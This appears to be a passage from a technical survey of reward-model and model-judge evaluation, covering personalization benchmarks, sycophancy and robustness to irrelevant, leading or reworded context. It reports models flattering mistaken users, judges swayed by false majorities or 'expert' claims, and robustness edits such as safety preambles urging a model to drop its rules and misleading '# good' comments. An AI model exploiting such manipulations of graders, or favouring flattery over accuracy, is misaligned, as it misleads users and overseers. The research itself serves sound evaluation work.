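In practice, a developer also needs a source for the context. For the Chatbot Arena conversations, GPT-4 inferred a plausible context from the prompt and the two responses, which raised Mistral CARM's accuracy only from 77.2% to 78.1%. When GPT-4 was also given the winner of the vote, its contexts raised accuracy to 90.9%. These contexts may have revealed the answer, which is a risk in any test where the context is written with access to the label.

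A user's past choices can supply a context without that problem, as long as they concern other questions. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo relabel the test set from the point of view of five invented users. Mistral CARM agreed with 52.8% of these labels without a profile and 80.3% with the user's full profile. When GPT-4 Turbo inferred the profile from the user's choices, agreement was 63.7% with two choices and 76.2% with 32. So 32 choices gave most of the benefit of the full profile, although the invented users were probably more consistent than real ones.

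### Goals conveyed by examples

A reward model can also use the past choices directly. In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) trained a classifier reward model that processes a set of example comparisons before scoring a new response. Each example consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. The model's weights stay fixed after training, so changing the examples is the only way to change the standard it scores by.

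The model gives each response a utility u and a confidence s. The probability that the first response is better is μ = σ(u₁ − u₂), as in the Bradley–Terry formula. The two confidences determine how narrowly the model's estimate concentrates around μ. A penalty during training pulls the estimate towards a uniform distribution, in which every probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. The penalty's weight is λ/N, where N is the number of examples, so the pull weakens as N grows.

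This design affects how a tester should compare contexts. For a pair whose first response is the chosen one, the training loss is lowest at

μ = (1 + N/λ) / (2 + N/λ).

With λ at 0.1, the researchers' chosen setting, μ is 11/12 for one example and 161/162 for sixteen, which correspond to margins of 2.4 and 5.1. Training therefore pushes the model towards larger margins when the context contains more examples, whatever they are about. A fair comparison of two contexts needs the same number of examples in each.

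To test reversals, Hong and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected labels in examples about safety, helpfulness and honesty. With enough swapped examples, the model followed the reversed standard on up to 89% of new pairs, preferring the more harmful or dishonest response. An ordinary classifier can't do this, because its standard is fixed once training ends. But because every label is swapped, a model could pass by reversing all its judgements whenever the examples contradict its usual ranking, without learning anything specific about what the imagined user values.

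A second experiment swapped a random fraction of the labels and measured how often the model followed the swapped preference on new pairs about moral dilemmas. By this measure, a model given examples with 30% of the labels swapped should follow the swapped preference 30% of the time. The average gap between the percentage of labels swapped and the percentage of swapped preferences followed was 9.9 points with eight examples and 7.6 points with 64. The model therefore responds to the degree of disagreement in the examples, but randomly swapped labels don't represent a coherent point of view. A real user who departs from the usual choices 30% of the time probably does so on particular subjects, and a useful reward model would have to identify them.

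In an experiment on competing goals, Hong and colleagues mixed examples in which the assistant should answer a harmless request with examples in which it should refuse a dangerous one. As the share of harmless requests grew, the model became more accurate on them and less accurate on dangerous ones. Ideally, it would learn both rules from a mixture. The version built on Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, could reach high accuracy on both with some mixtures, while the version built on Llama-3.2-3B showed a larger trade-off between the two.

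Steerability added little accuracy on ordinary judgements. On RM-Bench, a general test of reward models, the steerable model's accuracy rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64, while an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model scored 70.2% with no examples.

### Benchmarks with one user for each pair

Two larger benchmarks test whether reward models can identify the response that suits a particular user. Neither pairs that user with someone who should prefer the other response, so a model can score well by recognising general quality.

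*Personalized RewardBench*, released in April 2026, contains 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user. Every question comes with a list of points the user wants the answer to address. Gemini 3 Flash, a language model from Google, wrote one response to cover the points and another to avoid them. Human annotators then rated both responses from 1 to 5.

| Quality rated | Preferred response | Rejected response |
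|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the user's points | 4.84 to 4.93 | 1.44 to 1.49 |
| Factual accuracy | 4.94 to 4.99 | 4.55 to 4.72 |
| Relevance | 4.97 to 4.99 | 4.50 to 4.63 |
| Helpfulness | 4.89 to 4.97 | 4.30 to 4.55 |

The ranges cover the three subject areas. The preferred responses have higher average ratings on every general quality, although the paper concludes that the responses differ only in how well they serve the individual. These differences of 0.3 to 0.7 points are small compared with the gap in coverage, but a reward model could use them to identify the preferred response without knowing the user.

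The main results come from evaluators that had no user profile. Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate, with 72.4% on the arts, 75.9% on lifestyle and 75.5% on society. InternLM2-7B, the best classifier on two of the three subjects, scored 66.0%, 71.7% and 75.0%. These percentages measure how often the answer the user prefers is also the one that looks better in general, not how well the models use personal information.

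The paper also tested whether writing style alone can identify the correct response. A simple classifier given only the frequencies of words such as "the" and "of" chose correctly 61% to 65% of the time. This was close to the accuracy of several reward models, although the classifier, unlike them, had trained on similar pairs. Rewriting all the responses in different words changed the accuracy of six reward models by at most 2.1 points. Style can therefore separate the responses to some extent, but the reward models probably don't depend much on exact wording.

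Other experiments in *Personalized RewardBench* did add personal information. Inserting up to ten of the user's earlier questions into the prompt made existing reward models less accurate on average. A separate model that converted this history into a list of likely wishes avoided the loss and often improved on the result without a profile. When Gemini 3 Flash received the true list of points, its accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%. The pattern resembles the gap between criteria and scenarios in the pizza data. Evaluators do well when somebody tells them what to look for, and much less well when they have to infer it. (The 99% is also a generous ceiling, because the same model had written the responses from the same list.)

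Training with user information did not reliably solve the problem. The researchers fine-tuned five kinds of personalised reward model and tested each on the three subjects. Adding a summary of the user's history improved 12 of the 15 results for models built on Llama 3.1 8B, but only 5 of the 15 for models built on the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

*PersonaFeedback* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the evaluator an explicit description of the user, so the evaluator does not have to infer one. Nine people judged which response suited that user better and was more helpful, producing 8,298 pairs. The easy pairs contain a personalised response and a generic or badly matched one. The medium and hard pairs contain two similar responses, and the judges agreed less on the hard ones.

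The best reward model, which has 70 billion parameters, scored 79.0% overall, and GPT-4.1, the best language model in the comparison, scored 80.0%. Another reward model, ArmoRM, scored 64.8%. On the hard pairs, even the leading models were right only about 70% of the time. The human judges also disagreed more about these pairs, so perfect accuracy may not be attainable.

Some easy pairs may be solvable without the description. Tao and colleagues used a reward model to estimate how wordy each response was. For easy questions tailored to a particular user, choosing the wordier response was correct 84% of the time, compared with 85.2% for the best reward model. On the hard pairs, choosing the wordier response was correct only 61% of the time. Personalised answers naturally contain more detail, so a reward model that prefers detail can appear to understand the user.

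The language models that Tao and colleagues tested chose better with a description than without one, so judging general quality alone isn't enough to solve the benchmark. But a direct test of reward models would pair the same two responses with a second user who should have the opposite preference. *Personalized RewardBench* could be extended this way by finding a user whose wishes the rejected response meets.

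### When a remembered preference should not apply

Many chatbots now store what users have told them and add it to later conversations. Following a stored preference can be a mistake even when the preference is true and on topic. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, September 2026) tests whether assistants notice this with a set of 1,227 paired situations. In each pair, the situation changes while the preference, the request and the four possible replies stay the same.

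In one pair, the user likes food so spicy that it numbs the mouth and asks what to order at a noodle restaurant. The user is eating alone in the first situation, and in the second is sharing the bowl with someone who has been hiccuping since trying the table sauce. One reply recommends a Sichuan hot pot with extra chillies. Two others suggest something milder, one of them acknowledging that this departs from the user's taste, and the fourth answers a different question. The hot pot is the right recommendation only when the user is eating alone.

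The main measure is a difference:

Δ = (how often the model uses the preference when it fits) − (how often it uses it when it doesn't).

A model that always recommends the spicy dish uses the preference 100% of the time in both situations, so its Δ is 0. A model that never recommends it also has a Δ of 0. Only a model that behaves differently in the two situations can get a positive score, and a perfect model gets 100 points. Like a margin shift, Δ cancels any tendency that is the same in both situations.

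The benchmark has two parts. In the first, the model chooses among the four replies, much as a judge would. In the second, it writes its own answer, as a policy does. The table shows results for four of the eight assistants.

| Assistant | Uses preference when it fits (choosing) | Uses it when it doesn't (choosing) | Δ (choosing) | Both choices right | Both written answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
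| Claude Opus 5 | 76.4% | 11.5% | 64.9 | 66.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.2% | 14.7% | 56.6 | 57.9% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.9% | 22.9% | 56.0 | 57.9% | 18.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 75.1% | 57.4% | 17.7 | 23.6% | 3.6% |

Most of the assistants distinguished the two situations fairly well when choosing from a list. But when writing, all eight usually followed the preference in both situations (in 71% to 92% of the pairs), even on pairs where the same assistant had chosen correctly both times. Seeing a milder option in a list may make it easier to set the preference aside.

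The difference measure, Δ, also helps show whether a change of instructions makes an assistant better at recognizing when a preference applies. A stricter prompt, which explained that a true preference may not apply, reduced Claude Opus 5's inappropriate choices from 11.5% to 3.6%, but it also reduced appropriate use from 76.4% to 67.6%. Δ therefore barely changed, from 64.9 to 64.0. The prompt made the assistant more reluctant to use the preference but no better at telling the situations apart. The same prompt raised Grok 4.6's Δ from 17.7 to 30.6.

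Part of the assistants' success at choosing doesn't depend on the remembered preference. When Lu and colleagues removed the preference for five assistants, Δ fell from 54–58 points to 28–37 points. Common sense about the situation therefore accounts for half or more of the measured difference. For example, extra chillies are a bad choice for a companion with hiccups, whatever the user likes. Removing the situation but keeping the preference brought Δ close to zero, as it should.

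Two people checked 200 of the pairs after the researchers revised the situations in 107 of them. Both reviewers confirmed the intended direction in 180 pairs, including all 93 that had not changed. They agreed less about which replies were acceptable, so some of the choices counted as errors may be defensible.

The results for written answers are less certain, because another language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, graded them and nobody compared its grades with human judgements. In one example, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee had enough credit left for coffee from the self-service urn, but not for anything better. Claude Opus 5 advised skipping the urn, buying food with the credit and walking to another café later. The grader decided that this failed to respect the user's budget, but some users with a free afternoon, as this one had, might consider it good advice.

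Lu and colleagues tested assistants, not reward models, but their fixed replies would also suit a reward model. A tester could score the spicy hot pot and the mild noodle soup in both situations, with and without the stored preference, which gives four margins between the two scores. The preference should move the margin towards the hot pot when the user eats alone, and much less, if at all, when the user shares the bowl.

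## Experiments with irrelevant and leading context

A stated goal can justify a change in a reward model's ranking, but much of the text around a real question does not. Some of it is irrelevant and favours neither response, such as a remark that the user is on a train. Leading text pushes towards one response without giving evidence for it, as when a user guesses at the answer or claims that an expert agrees.

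Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the example of a user who asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise. It can't. Suppose that a reward model scores a correct response ("No") and a wrong one ("Yes") under four contexts, with these invented results:

| Text added to the question | Correct response | Wrong response | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
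| None | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| "I'm writing this on the train home." | 1.6 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| "I think the answer is yes, but I'm not sure." | 1.1 | 1.3 | −0.2 |
| "I think the answer is no, but I'm not sure." | 2.3 | −0.3 | 2.6 |

The correct response's score drops by 0.4 points when the user mentions the train and by 0.9 when the user guesses wrongly. Mentioning the train lowers both responses' scores equally, so their ranking stays the same, but the wrong guess puts the incorrect response ahead.

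A mistaken guess can be a good reason for the size of the margin to change. Someone who believes that muscle turns into fat needs an explanation more than someone with no opinion, so a response that only says "No" might deserve a lower score. It should still score higher than a response that confirms the mistake.

### Opinions about taste and opinions about fact

If a user asks for a film recommendation and adds "I think horror films are boring", a reward model should rank a comedy higher than it otherwise would, because the user's opinion is the best available evidence of what they will enjoy. Users are also the best source on their own circumstances, such as whether their oven runs hot. But a user's opinion on a factual question, such as one about muscle and fat, is not evidence of the correct answer.

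Requests for feedback fall in between. An author's pride in a short story isn't evidence that the story is good, but it may be a reason to phrase criticism gently. A fair test could therefore let the author's pride affect the tone of the preferred response but not its assessment of the story.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy, so counting all agreement as sycophancy would exaggerate the problem. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three datasets of human preferences with a grader that considered whether the user's claim was valid. The preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

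### Meaningless text and individual answers

The most detailed study of irrelevant text concerns language models that answer questions. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) generated random strings of three to eight letters, removed those common in English, and joined the rest into ten contexts of 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) each. They placed these contexts before up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks. Eight models answered every question 20 times without added text and twice with each of the ten contexts.

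For question i, let Δ_i be the share of correct answers with the added text minus the share without it. The average of Δ_i is the change in overall accuracy. Zhang and colleagues also report instability, which is the average of |Δ_i|, and worst-tail degradation, which is the average drop among the 10% of questions where accuracy falls most. The table shows four models' results on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning.

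| Model | Accuracy without added text | Average change (points) | Instability (points) | Average fall in the worst tenth (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

GPT-4.1's overall accuracy didn't change, because gains on some questions offset a drop of about 20 points on the worst-affected ones. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the random letters raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy by 8.5 points.

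Chance alone would produce some instability. If a model answers a question correctly half the time, two sets of 20 answers will differ in accuracy by about 13 points on average even when nothing has changed. Zhang and colleagues estimated this noise by resampling the answers given without added text, and subtracted it from the figures above. Their measure may still understate instability because Δ_i averages over ten contexts, so it is zero if half of the contexts help with a question and the other half hurt equally.

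A reward model's accuracy can stay the same even when meaningless text changes its rankings. If a model ranks 80 of 100 pairs correctly, and adding such text makes 8 of those wrong and 8 of the other 20 right, accuracy is still 80% but the flip rate is 16%.

It was hard to predict which answers would change. On MMLU-Pro, the changes in different models had an average correlation of 0.00. Answers tended to change more on questions where a model was already uncertain, but its uncertainty didn't predict whether they would improve or get worse. Ten tokens of added text were enough to cause some instability, but for GPT-5.4 the resulting changes had a correlation of only 0.08 with those caused by 10,000 tokens.

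When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to reason step by step before answering, its instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points, and its average drop in the worst tenth shrank from 19.7 to 6.4. This remedy can't be applied to a classifier reward model, because such a model returns a score without writing anything first.

These experiments did not include reward models, but there are reasons to expect similar flips in them. Most reward models start from a language model, and instability appeared in language models during pre-training and often increased with further training. In Google's Gemma 4 12B, for example, the average fall in the worst tenth was 24.5 points for the base model and 40.7 for the version trained to follow instructions. The percentages don't carry over to reward models, because training a reward head might reduce or increase the effect. The affected questions don't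 carry over either, since they differ even between language models.

The method does carry over, and it is cheaper with a classifier reward model, because a tester needs only one run per context and has no sampling noise to subtract. Several different strings of random letters are still necessary to separate a general effect from the quirks of one string. (Some reward-model benchmarks append usernames, links or an instruction to ignore the text above, which the next section covers.)

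Irrelevant text can shift a model's answers in a consistent direction. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) tested models that answer yes-or-no questions about images and found that unrelated text usually made them answer "yes" less often. The effect was generally larger when the prompt presented the text as possibly related to the image. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), reasoning models lost more accuracy when the distracting text was more similar to the question. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that earlier questions and answers from the same benchmark caused more instability than random letters did. A reward-model test that uses only random letters may therefore miss the more disruptive distractions in real conversations.

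### Reward models and mistaken users

The best-known early evidence on how leading text affects reward models comes from Anthropic's *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The researchers studied the reward model used to train Claude 2, which they call a preference model. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They then used the reward model to compare a sycophantic response with two kinds of truthful response.

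The reward model preferred the sycophantic response to a brief correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, the model usually preferred it, but on the hardest misconceptions it still chose the sycophantic response 45% of the time.

The 95% figure overstates the effect of the user's belief because the responses differed in quality. People wrote the corrections, which were brief and gave no details, while another preference model had selected each sycophantic response as the best of 4,096 attempts. The 45% figure may reflect the same misconceptions in the reward model rather than a preference for agreeing with the user, because the hardest misconceptions were those that Claude 2 rated most likely to be true.

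Sharma and colleagues also changed the context by adding a user's request for truthful answers, and the assistant's agreement, before the conversation. When the same reward model was used to select from a deliberately sycophantic model's responses, it selected fewer sycophantic answers with this addition than without it. The reward model could therefore identify some of the false answers but didn't penalise them enough by default.

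Shapira and colleagues tested three public reward models with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. In one type of prompt, the user suggests a wrong answer. In the other, the user challenges the assistant's first answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate. The main measure is the gap

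(average score of the agreeing responses) − (average score of the correcting responses),

which does not depend on the context offset. The gap was positive for roughly 30–40% of prompts, and slightly more often when the user challenged an earlier answer. The share was similar for all three reward models, so greater size didn't help within this range. The range is narrow, however, and one of the models, Beaver-7B, dates from 2023.

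The 30–40% figure comes only from prompts that contain the user's opinion. If the agreeing responses lead by 0.3 with the opinion and would also lead by 0.3 without it, the reward model prefers the wrong answer regardless of the opinion. If they would trail by 0.5 without it, the opinion has moved the gap by 0.8. Scoring the same 128 responses after the neutral question would distinguish these cases.

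The two sets of instructions may also have produced different styles. The instructions for agreement forbade acknowledging that the user might be wrong, which could make those responses sound more confident. Shapira and colleagues note that reward models may favour confident-sounding responses whether or not they are accurate.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compared versions of several language models saved at different stages of training and concluded that sycophancy arises mainly during pre-training and fine-tuning on example responses, with preference training playing a secondary role. A reward model built on one of these language models might therefore favour agreement before it is trained on any preference data.

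### Claimed majorities and experts

Model judges have been easier to test because a tester can add a sentence to the grading prompt. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) compared judges that reason at length before giving a verdict with judges that don't. They used four sets of preference pairs and questions from four MMLU-Pro subjects, each with ten possible answers. In one experiment, they added a false statement that most people favoured a wrong answer. In another, they added a statement attributing a wrong answer to an authority.

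The table shows the average change in accuracy across the four datasets of each kind. R1-70b is a reasoning model based on Llama 3.3, and DeepSeek-R1 is from the same family as DeepSeek-V3.

| Judge | Reasons at length | False majority, preferences | False majority, facts | False authority, preferences | False authority, facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | −7.3 | −1.0 | +5.3 | −6.5 |
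| Llama 3.3 | No | −36.5 | +0.5 | −0.8 | −13.8 |
| R1-70b | Yes | −27.8 | −3.0 | +3.0 | −19.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | −32.5 | −3.3 | −0.3 | −22.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | −20.5 | −2.3 | +2.5 | −11.3 |

False majorities distorted judgments about preferences far more than judgments about facts. This is partly reasonable, because popularity is some evidence of which response people would like but little evidence of the answer to a chemistry problem. A judge predicting human preferences also has no way to tell that the reported majority is invented. False authorities mostly distorted judgments about facts, which is less reasonable because the judges could in principle work out the answer.

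Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning judges are no more robust than non-reasoning judges to majority claims on preference data. In their results, however, both reasoning judges lost less accuracy on this test than their non-reasoning counterparts, although they still lost more than 20 points. When false authorities were cited on factual questions, DeepSeek-R1 lost about half as much accuracy as DeepSeek-V3, but R1-70b lost more than Llama 3.3.

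The apparent gains from false authorities should be interpreted cautiously. On one preference dataset, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 66% to 80% when an authority backed the wrong response. Most of this gain may come from an unusually low starting figure, since GPT-4o scored 76%, 78% and 80% on unaltered items from the same dataset in the other three experiments. Wang and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the citation may have prompted more careful checking.

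In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested a small judge, Qwen3-4B, with and without its reasoning mode. They sampled 1,000 items from RewardBench and added either a claim that 90% of people preferred one of the responses or an irrelevant passage about one of the assistants, such as its volunteer work at an animal shelter.

| Added text | Verdicts that stayed the same, without reasoning | Verdicts that stayed the same, with reasoning |
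|---|---|---|
| Claimed majority | 86.6% | 91.8% |
| Irrelevant passage | 89.2% | 93.8% |

Reasoning reduced the number of changed verdicts with both the irrelevant passage and the claimed majority. But with or without reasoning, the share of changed verdicts was only 2 to 3 percentage points higher with the claimed majority than with the irrelevant passage. Much of the instability may therefore come from adding any text, or from the judge's random sampling, and reasoning seems to have reduced mainly that part. The percentages don't show in which direction the verdicts changed, so the claimed majority could still influence the judge more than they suggest.

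A judge that can check the facts can still be swayed by misleading context. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a judge that could inspect a database after an AI agent had moved 200 rows of data. The judge confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, but it still failed the agent when the prompt included a false assessment by an "expert". The score it gave the agent fell from 0.99 to 0.70.

### Controls for a fair test

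A tester who adds only a wrong opinion can't tell whether a reward model favours agreement or reacts to opinions in general. A mirror condition, in which the user states the opposite opinion in otherwise identical words, separates the two. Let m₊ be the margin of the correct response over the wrong one when the user's opinion is right, m₋ the margin when it is wrong, and m₀ the margin with a control sentence. Then

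pull towards the user's opinion = (m₊ − m₋) / 2,

effect of stating any opinion = (m₊ + m₋) / 2 − m₀.

In the muscle example, m₊ is 2.6, m₋ is −0.2 and m₀, from the remark about the train, is 1.5. The pull towards the user's opinion is 1.4, and stating any opinion lowers the margin by a further 0.3. A test with only the wrong opinion would have attributed the whole fall of 1.7 to agreement. (The 0.3 could also mean that wrong opinions pull harder than right ones. These three margins can't distinguish the two explanations.)

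*The Silent Judge* (2025) tested model judges by labelling one response as written by a human and the other as written by a language model, then swapping the labels. Because the responses stayed the same, their quality couldn't explain a systematic shift in the verdicts. The judges favoured responses labelled "expert" over those labelled "human", and "human" over "LLM", with shifts of up to 22%.

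A mirror condition, in which the majority is correct, can also show whether an apparent fix really works. Wang and colleagues tried to protect judges from majority claims by giving them five worked examples. The majority is wrong in the one example they print for this purpose. On one preference dataset, the judges' average accuracy was 64% without a majority claim, 47% with a false one, and 74% with a false one and the worked examples. The examples therefore did more than cancel the effect of the false claim. The judges may have learned to choose whichever response the majority rejected, which would raise accuracy only as long as the majority was always wrong. Testing them with correct majorities would show whether they had learned this.

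The control sentence should match the leading sentence in length and position, and should mention the same response if the leading sentence mentions one. Even a sentence irrelevant to quality can make judges less likely to choose the response it mentions. Wang and colleagues added irrelevant sentences such as "Answer A will go hiking this weekend" to preference pairs. On one dataset, the five judges' average accuracy fell from 75% to 57% when the sentence was about the correct response, and rose to 84% when it was about the wrong one.

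The tester should try the added text both before and after the question, because a result from one position may not hold in the other. With a pairwise judge, each response should also appear first in half of the trials. On the same dataset, DeepSeek-V3 chose correctly 39% of the time when the correct response came first and 93% when it came second. If the leading sentence always endorsed the second response, a tester could easily mistake this position bias for deference to the user.

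The strength and timing of a user's objection also need separate tests. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) points out that SycEval, a sycophancy benchmark for language models, changes both at once. The paper also cites work that found measured sycophancy depends substantially on whether the user asks a question or makes an assertion.

Every condition should use the same correct and incorrect responses. This is harder when a test includes flattery, as JudgeBiasBench does. This benchmark, from *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026), covers 12 kinds of bias in both classifier reward models and model judges. In its sycophancy example, a user believes that 0.11 is larger than 0.9, and the wrong response tells the user "You are absolutely correct." A reward model could prefer that response because of the user's belief or because of the flattering words. Scoring both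 responses again without the stated belief would help to separate these causes.

JudgeBiasBench measures bias only on judgements that were correct before the change. This keeps a judge's ordinary mistakes from counting as bias, but it leaves out wrong judgements that become right. In the earlier example with 100 pairs, the measure would count the 8 judgements that became wrong and miss the 8 that became right.

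## Benchmarks that reword or reformat the input

A tester can also keep the context fixed and change how the question and responses are written. Typos, synonyms and odd formatting are common in real conversations, and they rarely give a reason to prefer a different answer. reWordBench (Wu et al.) and Reward Auditor (Zang et al.) are two large tests of whether reward models are robust to such changes.

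### The 28 edits in reWordBench

Wu and colleagues edited pairs of responses from RewardBench in 28 ways. Nine of the edits use fixed templates, ten imitate naturally occurring noise, and nine apply only to code, mathematics or safety questions. Many of the paper's examples start from the prompt "Name two animal species that live in the ocean," for which the preferred response is "Dolphin and shark" and the rejected response lists three animals.

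| Group | Edit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Template | Add quotation marks | Ten marks on each side of the prompt and of both responses |
| Template | Show an answer and say to ignore it | The preferred response appears before the prompt |
| Natural noise | Paraphrase | "Identify two species of animals that inhabit the sea." |
| Natural noise | Hit neighbouring keys | "Dolphin anw shark." |
| Natural noise | Convert to speech and back | "Dolphin in Shark." |
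| Natural noise | Use look-alike characters | A Cyrillic letter replaces the Latin "e" |
| Code | Add misleading comments | "# bad" follows each line of the preferred program and "# good" each line of the other |
| Mathematics | Swap answer formats | The correct answer loses its box and the wrong one gains it |
| Safety | Add a preamble | A long introduction urges the assistant to drop its safety rules |

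Because some of these edits may make a response slightly worse, the researchers require only that the order of the two responses survives:

r(x, y_w) > r(x, y_l) exactly when r(x̃, ỹ_w) > r(x̃, ỹ_l),

where y_w is the preferred response, y_l is the rejected one and the tildes mark edited text. This weaker condition also lets them include judges that only choose between two responses.

The argument for comparing rankings assumes that both responses receive the same edit, but some edits affect them differently. The misleading comments are still a fair test, because comments don't change what a program does. The edit that shows the preferred answer in advance is less clearly fair. If a prompt contains "Dolphin and shark." and tells the assistant to ignore it, a response that repeats those words could reasonably look like a failure to follow instructions.

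Two template edits encode the prompt in a simple cipher and leave the responses readable. These partly test whether a model can decode the prompt, since a model that can't has no way to know which response answers it. (For the cipher that shifts letters by two places, the explanation printed in the paper wrongly describes a shift of 13.)

### How ten reward models responded

Wu and colleagues tested seven classifier reward models with 3 to 27 billion parameters and three judges with 8 or 70 billion. All ten ranked near the top of RewardBench's leaderboard in December 2024. The table shows the percentage accuracy of three of the classifiers and one judge, Skywork-Critic, before and after some of the edits.

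| Edit | Skywork 8B | InternLM2 20B | Skywork 27B | Skywork-Critic 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks | 91 → 92 | 92 → 91 | 79 → 77 | 95 → 95 |
| Answer shown, with "ignore" | 91 → 82 | 92 → 83 | 79 → 64 | 95 → 81 |
| Paraphrase | 91 → 75 | 88 → 80 | 83 → 68 | 92 → 82 |
| Neighbouring keys | 91 → 87 | 88 → 82 | 83 → 66 | 92 → 90 |
| Look-alike characters | 90 → 59 | 88 → 53 | 83 → 63 | 92 → 59 |
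| "# bad" in both programs | 93 → 93 | 96 → 94 | 80 → 60 | 99 → 99 |
| "# bad" and "# good" | 93 → 22 | 96 → 56 | 80 → 39 | 99 → 42 |
| Answer formats swapped | 95 → 73 | 94 → 95 | 91 → 71 | 97 → 83 |

The mathematics result exposes a flaw in RewardBench. In every mathematics item, the correct response has its final answer in a box, and the wrong response has it under the heading "# Answer". A program that only looked for the box would score 100% before the swap and 0% after it. Skywork 8B fell from just over 95% to 73%, so it seems to have relied partly on the box. InternLM2 evidently did not, since its accuracy rose by a point.

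A simple model of the fall is that the correct response leads by q because of its content, and the box adds b to the margin. The margin is then q + b in the original and q − b after the swap. Accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive margin, which means q above −b before the swap and q above b after it. The fall of about 22 points is therefore the share of pairs in which the content of the two responses separates their scores by less than b. Under these assumptions, Skywork 8B's accuracy on content alone lies between 73% and 95%. Putting both answers in the same format would measure that accuracy directly.

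In the programming tests, the ten models' accuracy fell to between 10% and 63% when the preferred program contained the comment "# bad" and the other contained "# good". In a control where both programs contained "# bad", accuracy changed by 7 points or less for eight of the ten. The models were therefore reacting mainly to the content of the comments rather than their presence, much as the judges in the previous section reacted to false endorsements.

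Another edit appends the rejected program to the preferred one, and vice versa. The added code comes after a return statement, so it never runs and doesn't change what either program does. Skywork 8B's accuracy still fell from 93% to 15%. This may be because a classifier computes its score at the end of the response, where the other program now appears. But that is only a guess, and it wouldn't explain why the accuracy of Skywork-Critic, a judge, fell from 99% to 49%.

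The effects of the safety preambles varied widely between judges. Skywork-Critic 70B lost at most 3 points with any of the four preambles, while another judge of the same size fell from 91% to 8% with one of them.

The classifier that was most accurate on the original items lost first place under 18 of the 28 edits. Wu and colleagues conclude that RewardBench may not rank reward models faithfully. The changes in first place are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because three of the seven classifiers started at 92% on the full set of 2,985 items. The standard error at that accuracy is about half a percentage point, so a small change could easily put a different model first.

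The reported drops in accuracy are also net changes, so pairs that flip from right to wrong are offset by pairs that flip from wrong to right. For one classifier, QRM 8B, adding "# bad" to both programs raised accuracy from 70% to 91%. The edit must have changed the order of at least a fifth of the pairs, but it counts as an improvement in an average of accuracy drops.

### A penalty for scoring paraphrases differently

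To make a reward model more stable, Wu and colleagues trained it to give paraphrases similar scores. They started from HelpSteer2's rated responses and used a language model to paraphrase each response y as ỹ. The training then minimised

(r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²,

where s is the human rating and α, which they set to 10, is the weight of the penalty. They compared the result with a standard model, trained without the penalty, and with a model trained by data augmentation. Data augmentation treats the paraphrase as another example with the same rating:

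(r(x, y) − s)² + (r(x, ỹ) − s)².

Both methods give zero loss when the two scores equal the rating, but they penalise different mistakes. Suppose the rating is 4. One reward model scores the response 3.8 and its paraphrase 3.2, while another scores both 3.0. Under data augmentation, the losses are 0.68 and 2.00, so training favours the first model, which is more accurate. With the penalty, they are 3.64 and 1.00, so training favours the second, which is consistent but less accurate.

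The results are similar, with accuracy falling as stability improves. All figures are percentages or percentage points, averaged over the edits that apply to each part of RewardBench. The Chat Hard part contains conversations whose responses differ subtly.

| Part of RewardBench | Training | Original accuracy | Accuracy after edits | Drop for paraphrases | Drop for other edits | Overall drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
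| Chat | Standard | 93.6 | 78.3 | 5.0 | 15.9 | 15.3 |
| | Augmentation | 93.0 | 80.8 | 3.1 | 12.7 | 12.2 |
| | Penalty | 90.5 | 82.6 | 1.4 | 8.3 | 7.9 |
| Chat Hard | Standard | 70.6 | 54.1 | 6.6 | 17.1 | 16.6 |
| | Augmentation | 67.5 | 54.6 | 6.8 | 13.3 | 12.9 |
| | Penalty | 66.4 | 57.7 | 6.4 | 8.9 | 8.7 |
| Safety | Standard | 84.6 | 75.3 | 11.8 | 9.1 | 9.2 |
| | Augmentation | 79.8 | 72.6 | 2.4 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
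| | Penalty | 78.9 | 73.1 | 3.9 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Reasoning | Standard | 86.6 | 65.9 | 4.9 | 21.9 | 20.7 |
| | Augmentation | 85.2 | 67.0 | 4.9 | 19.3 | 18.2 |
| | Penalty | 84.9 | 69.1 | 5.5 | 16.6 | 15.8 |

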